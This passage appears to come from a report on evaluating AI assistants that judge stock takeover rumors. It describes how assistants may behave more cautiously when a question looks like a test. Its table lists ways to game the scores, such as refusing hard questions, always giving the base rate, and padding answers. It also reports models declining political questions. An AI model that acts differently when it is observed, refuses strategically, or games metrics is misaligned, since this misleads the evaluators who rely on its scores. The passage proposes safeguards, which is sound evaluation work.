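Ordinary wording ("why is this up 12%??") and consistent dates would remove the obvious clues that a question is a test. Researchers can then check for remaining clues by comparing an app's live answer with its answer to the same question in the frozen test, using the same saved pages. If the app is consistently more cautious in the frozen test, its scores there are probably too favorable.

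Developers can also improve a score without improving the assistant:

| Measure | A way to game it | A safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Refuse the hard questions | Score each refusal as a 50% forecast |
| Calibration | Give the base rate every time | Report the improvement over the base rate |
| Rubric | Add a standard time stamp, many links and a long warning | Check each detail against the saved pages, and limit the length |
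| Needless refusals | Answer everything | Include requests to spread a false report |
| Unrequested advice | Never discuss a decision | Include users who ask for help with one |
| User experiment | Make people doubt every report | Include true rumors |

Refusals are already a practical problem. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined certain questions, mostly about politics, so some runs were missing forecasts. Each run's score covered only the questions the model had answered.

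Bold guessing is harder to prevent because the outcomes of rumors are linked, and far more takeover rumors come true in some years than in others. If a developer entered several versions of an assistant, some inclined to believe rumors and others to doubt them, one would probably happen to suit the year. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, which makes it less likely that the same version will be lucky each time.

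An assistant could also copy the probability implied by the share price. That is a legitimate use of evidence, but it adds little to what traders already believe. Researchers should calculate the implied probability for each takeover rumor and report whether the assistant's estimates were more accurate than that probability.

Developers could train a model on the test, so researchers should keep some of the rumors private and regularly replace the set with new ones from the live arm.
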